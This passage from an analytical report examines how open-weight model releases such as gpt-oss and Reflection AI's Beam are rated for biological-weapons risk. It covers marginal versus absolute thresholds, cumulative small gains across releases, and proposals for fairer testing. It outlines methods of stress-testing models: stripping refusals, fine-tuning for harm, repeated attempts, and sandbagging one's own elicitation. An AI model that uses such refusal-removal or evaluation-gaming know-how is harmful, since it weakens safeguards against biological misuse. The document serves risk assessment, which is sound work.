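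Wallace and colleagues expect that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival model that still scored higher was probably more capable.

Correcting the comparison raises the risk estimate for the rival, which people can already download. The new model is no safer in itself, and its score in the invented example is still 62. The correction lowers the marginal risk of the release, but it also means that the models already in circulation are more dangerous than they looked.

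Benchmark scores leave out other differences that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. A model that only matches other models' scores could still add risk if it runs on much cheaper hardware. Comparisons also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

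### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small releases points to a serious weakness in judging each release only by what it adds.

Suppose the danger threshold is 70, the best open-weight model scores 60, and developers treat a gain of 2 points as small. Five successive releases, scoring 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70, would each pass, even though the last would reach the threshold. Measurement error makes this gradual rise easier to miss. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so each developer could truthfully report that its model was "within noise" of the last one. Each gain would look even smaller if the comparison models were fine-tuned too.

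The total increase may happen quickly. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If the same lag held for biology, an open-weight model would have reached a similar level by about July 2026. This is a rough estimate, because the lag in biology may differ from the general one and the update does not report that any open-weight model has crossed the High threshold.

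Developers therefore need to consider absolute risk as well. An absolute threshold is most useful before any open-weight model has crossed it. Once one has, withholding an equally capable model prevents little harm, so the marginal view becomes more reasonable. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the first model to cross the threshold, and its developer may not know it is the first if nobody has measured the others properly.

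### How Beam received a "Limited" rating

Reflection AI relied mainly on marginal risk when it released Beam. The company was founded in 2024, and Beam is its first open-weight model, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*.

The Beam technical report, dated November 2026, rates the model "Limited" for biological weapons under Reflection AI's Open Safety Framework. A Limited rating means the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand threats, "relative to comparable open-weight models". The report gives no benchmark score at which the biology rating would change.

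Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the results in percent. The expert figures are reference scores for people with relevant training, most of whom answered only questions in their own field.

| Test | Beam | Best other open model | Beam's rank among 13 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 8 | 33 |
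| Rare specialist knowledge | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 8 | 14 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | Joint 3 | 21.1 |
| Work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0 | 60.7 (GLM-5.2) | 1 | 31 |
| Designing DNA fragments | 82.1 | 100 (three models) | 11 | Not given |
| Evading DNA screening | 27.9 | 46.2 (Kimi K3) | 11 | Not given |

Reflection AI also considered Beam's refusals of dangerous requests and a small trial with novices, which had no comparison group working without a model. It weighed these results alongside "real-world barriers to misuse that lie outside the model" and the availability of similar models.

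The technical report describes no test in which Reflection AI fine-tuned Beam for harm or trained it to stop refusing, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on Beam's capabilities. But Reflection AI treated all 13 models in its comparison alike, which OpenAI did not do in its own comparison.

The scores support only the conclusion that Beam, as released, adds little to the biological capability already available. It came first on only one test, by 0.3 points. But refusals may have lowered some of its scores, since three of the four knowledge tests counted a refusal as a wrong answer. On the fourth, leaving out refusals for every model moved Beam from eighth place to sixth. On the test of evading DNA screening, it rose from eleventh to fifth when Reflection AI counted each model's best of three attempts. An attacker can remove refusals and make repeated attempts, so those higher ranks are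 arguably more relevant.

The effect of further training is less clear. Beam's scores were still climbing when its main RL run ended, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). That run used about 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, which is far more computing than most attackers could obtain. However, an attacker needs improvement in only one field and would not have to work out the method from nothing, because Reflection AI published its training recipes along with the weights (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, 16 October 2026). The company also lists further fine-tuning among Beam's intended uses, so METR's example of the biology start-up is close to what Reflection AI hopes customers will do.

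Two parts of the reasoning are weak. Beam's refusals offer little protection because users can remove them, and the appeal to outside barriers is too general to check. Reflection AI does not say which barriers it means or how much each one reduces the risk, and it uses almost the same sentence to support its rating for chemical weapons. Obstacles such as a lack of materials can make an attack unlikely, but they affect users of every model equally, so they don't show that Beam adds less risk than another model would.

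The larger problem is the definition of "Limited". On the test of work with dangerous pathogens, all 13 models scored well above the expert reference. Even if all of them were dangerous, a new model that matched them would still be rated Limited. The framework, as the technical report describes it, therefore can't detect a gradual rise in risk across releases.

Reflection AI had planned to publish its safety results alongside the weights, but the technical report is dated at least two weeks after the weights were released. Unless an earlier version came out with the weights, outsiders could not examine the reasons for the rating until after the release, when it could no longer be reversed.

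### When an exaggerated estimate changes the decision

An error in a worst-case test matters for a release decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

| | The test overstates the danger | The test understates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate below the threshold | Releasing is correct, and the model is safer than it looks | The developer may release a dangerous model and be unable to recall it |
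| Estimate above the threshold | The developer may withhold a useful model that is safe | Withholding is correct, and the model is more dangerous than it looks |

The estimate for gpt-oss is in the top row, so a critic of its release would have to argue that the test understated the danger. The view that worst-case tests overstate risk gives no reason to object to this release, but it matters for a future model that scores above the threshold.

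Whether a test error changes the release decision also depends on its size. If the threshold were 70, releasing a model that scored 62 would be a mistake only if the test understated its ability by at least 8 points, and withholding a model that scored 74 would be a mistake only if the test overstated its ability by more than 4. Outsiders can't do this calculation for gpt-oss because OpenAI has not published its biology thresholds.

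### The costs of releasing and of waiting

The two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let p be the chance that a model is really above the threshold, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and B the benefit lost by withholding it if it is not. Ignoring any benefit from releasing a dangerous model, release is the better choice when:

p × H < (1 − p) × B

The break-even value of the chance p is B / (B + H), where B is the lost benefit and H is the harm. If the harm would be 99 times as large as the lost benefit, the developer should release only if p is below 1%. If it would be 9 times as large, the limit is 10%.

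Delaying a release usually loses less of its benefit than withholding the model permanently. Suppose three more months of testing would lose a tenth of B but reveal any danger. With harm 99 times as large as B, the delay would be worthwhile if p were above about 0.1%. This favours waiting, provided the extra testing would settle a real doubt.

Supporters of open release think this kind of calculation usually leaves out most of B. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the European think tank CFG that also stresses the risks, says that open-weight models enable breakthrough research and broaden access to powerful tools. Businesses can run them on their own machines, adapt them and keep their data private. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) calls open release essential to American technological leadership, economic growth and national security, and argues that competition produces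 better products faster. Reflection AI says that open weights spread the benefits of AI among many people instead of leaving them with a few companies.

They also think openness improves safety, because researchers can inspect an open model, attack it and publish what they find. Reflection AI's *frontier open intelligence* contrasts this work with "security through obscurity". Much of the evidence about tampering exists only because outsiders could download the models. Open-weight models also helped Hugging Face investigate the intrusion it suffered.

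Cautious estimates can also compound. If evaluators multiply four quantities, such as the attacker's skill and the number of attackers, and set each one 1.5 times too high as a precaution, the result is about five times too high. Developers who do this for every model could withhold useful models indefinitely because of a danger that no realistic attacker poses. Even a short delay can become a permanent lag if it is repeated with each release, and users may turn to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

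Supporters can add that a second model of equal ability does almost no extra harm, while ordinary users still gain from a second supplier through lower prices and more choice. Beam is a possible example. It trails the best open models on coding tests, but Reflection AI claims that it needs three to four times less computing power than many comparable models to produce an answer. (Help Net Security advises treating that figure as a rough guide.)

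This is a good argument for releasing a model that is no more dangerous than those people can already download. But it depends on a fair comparison of worst cases, which neither OpenAI nor Reflection AI carried out, and it does not apply to the first model to cross a threshold. The argument about inspection is also limited, because a developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

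Developers can get some of the benefits without immediately publishing the weights. CFG proposes tiered release, in which a developer shares more capable models under suitable conditions and restricts access where there is a credible threat of misuse. For example, a developer could first offer a model through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and finally publish them. Early customers would reveal some kinds of misuse, but they would be using the version with safeguards, so their use could not replace a test of what happens after fine-tuning.

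### Changes to the tests

Several changes to the tests would make an overestimate of risk easier to recognise, but the review by Paskov and colleagues showed that many developers have more basic work to do first.

Evaluators could follow Zhang's advice to match the methods to the attacker by testing in stages. They might start with the released model, then remove its refusals with a public tool, add web browsing, fine-tune it on public data, and finally use private data and a large budget. They would report the cost and score for each stage. If the model crossed the threshold only at the last stage, few people could reach that level without help, and the claim that the test overstates risk would have some support. If it crossed once its refusals were removed, that claim would fail, because almost anyone could do the same. The highest result would still matter, since one group could publish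 a tuned model for everyone else to use.

Tuning the comparison models equally would correct the bias in the gpt-oss comparison. OpenAI lacked the capacity to do this for every rival, but a less demanding version would tune only the one or two strongest, using only anti-refusal training and browsing, which helped gpt-oss most in biology. However, the same training may not elicit every model's full capabilities, particularly when a company has designed the method for its own model.

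A developer that wants to show low marginal risk also has an incentive to make rival models score high and its own score low. OpenAI's uneven comparison worked against that interest. But if a developer were expected to tune all the models equally, it could make its marginal risk look lower by putting less effort into tuning its own. It would therefore be better for an independent body to do the tuning, and that body could reuse the tuned rival models to assess the next release. It would have to guard them closely, because they would be the kind of dangerous fine-tuned models that the tests are meant to assess.

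Neither change would stop a gradual rise. To stop one, developers could compare each model with the best open-weight model from a fixed date as well as with the latest one. In the example of five releases, the last model is only 2 points better than the one before it but 10 points better than the original. Developers could also set the limit for release somewhat below the danger threshold, in case attackers find better methods later.

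Trials with people would test whether high scores lead to practical help. They are too slow and expensive for every release, so developers could reserve them for models that score near or above the threshold, where the result might change the release decision. A company could also run a trial on an existing model with similar scores while it is still training the new one.

A large gain for novices in such a trial would be strong evidence against release, even if the benchmark scores were moderate. A finding of no gain would be weaker evidence for release, because even the trial with 153 people could not rule out a doubling of a low success rate. It would also provide little evidence about skilled attackers, who might use the same model quite differently.
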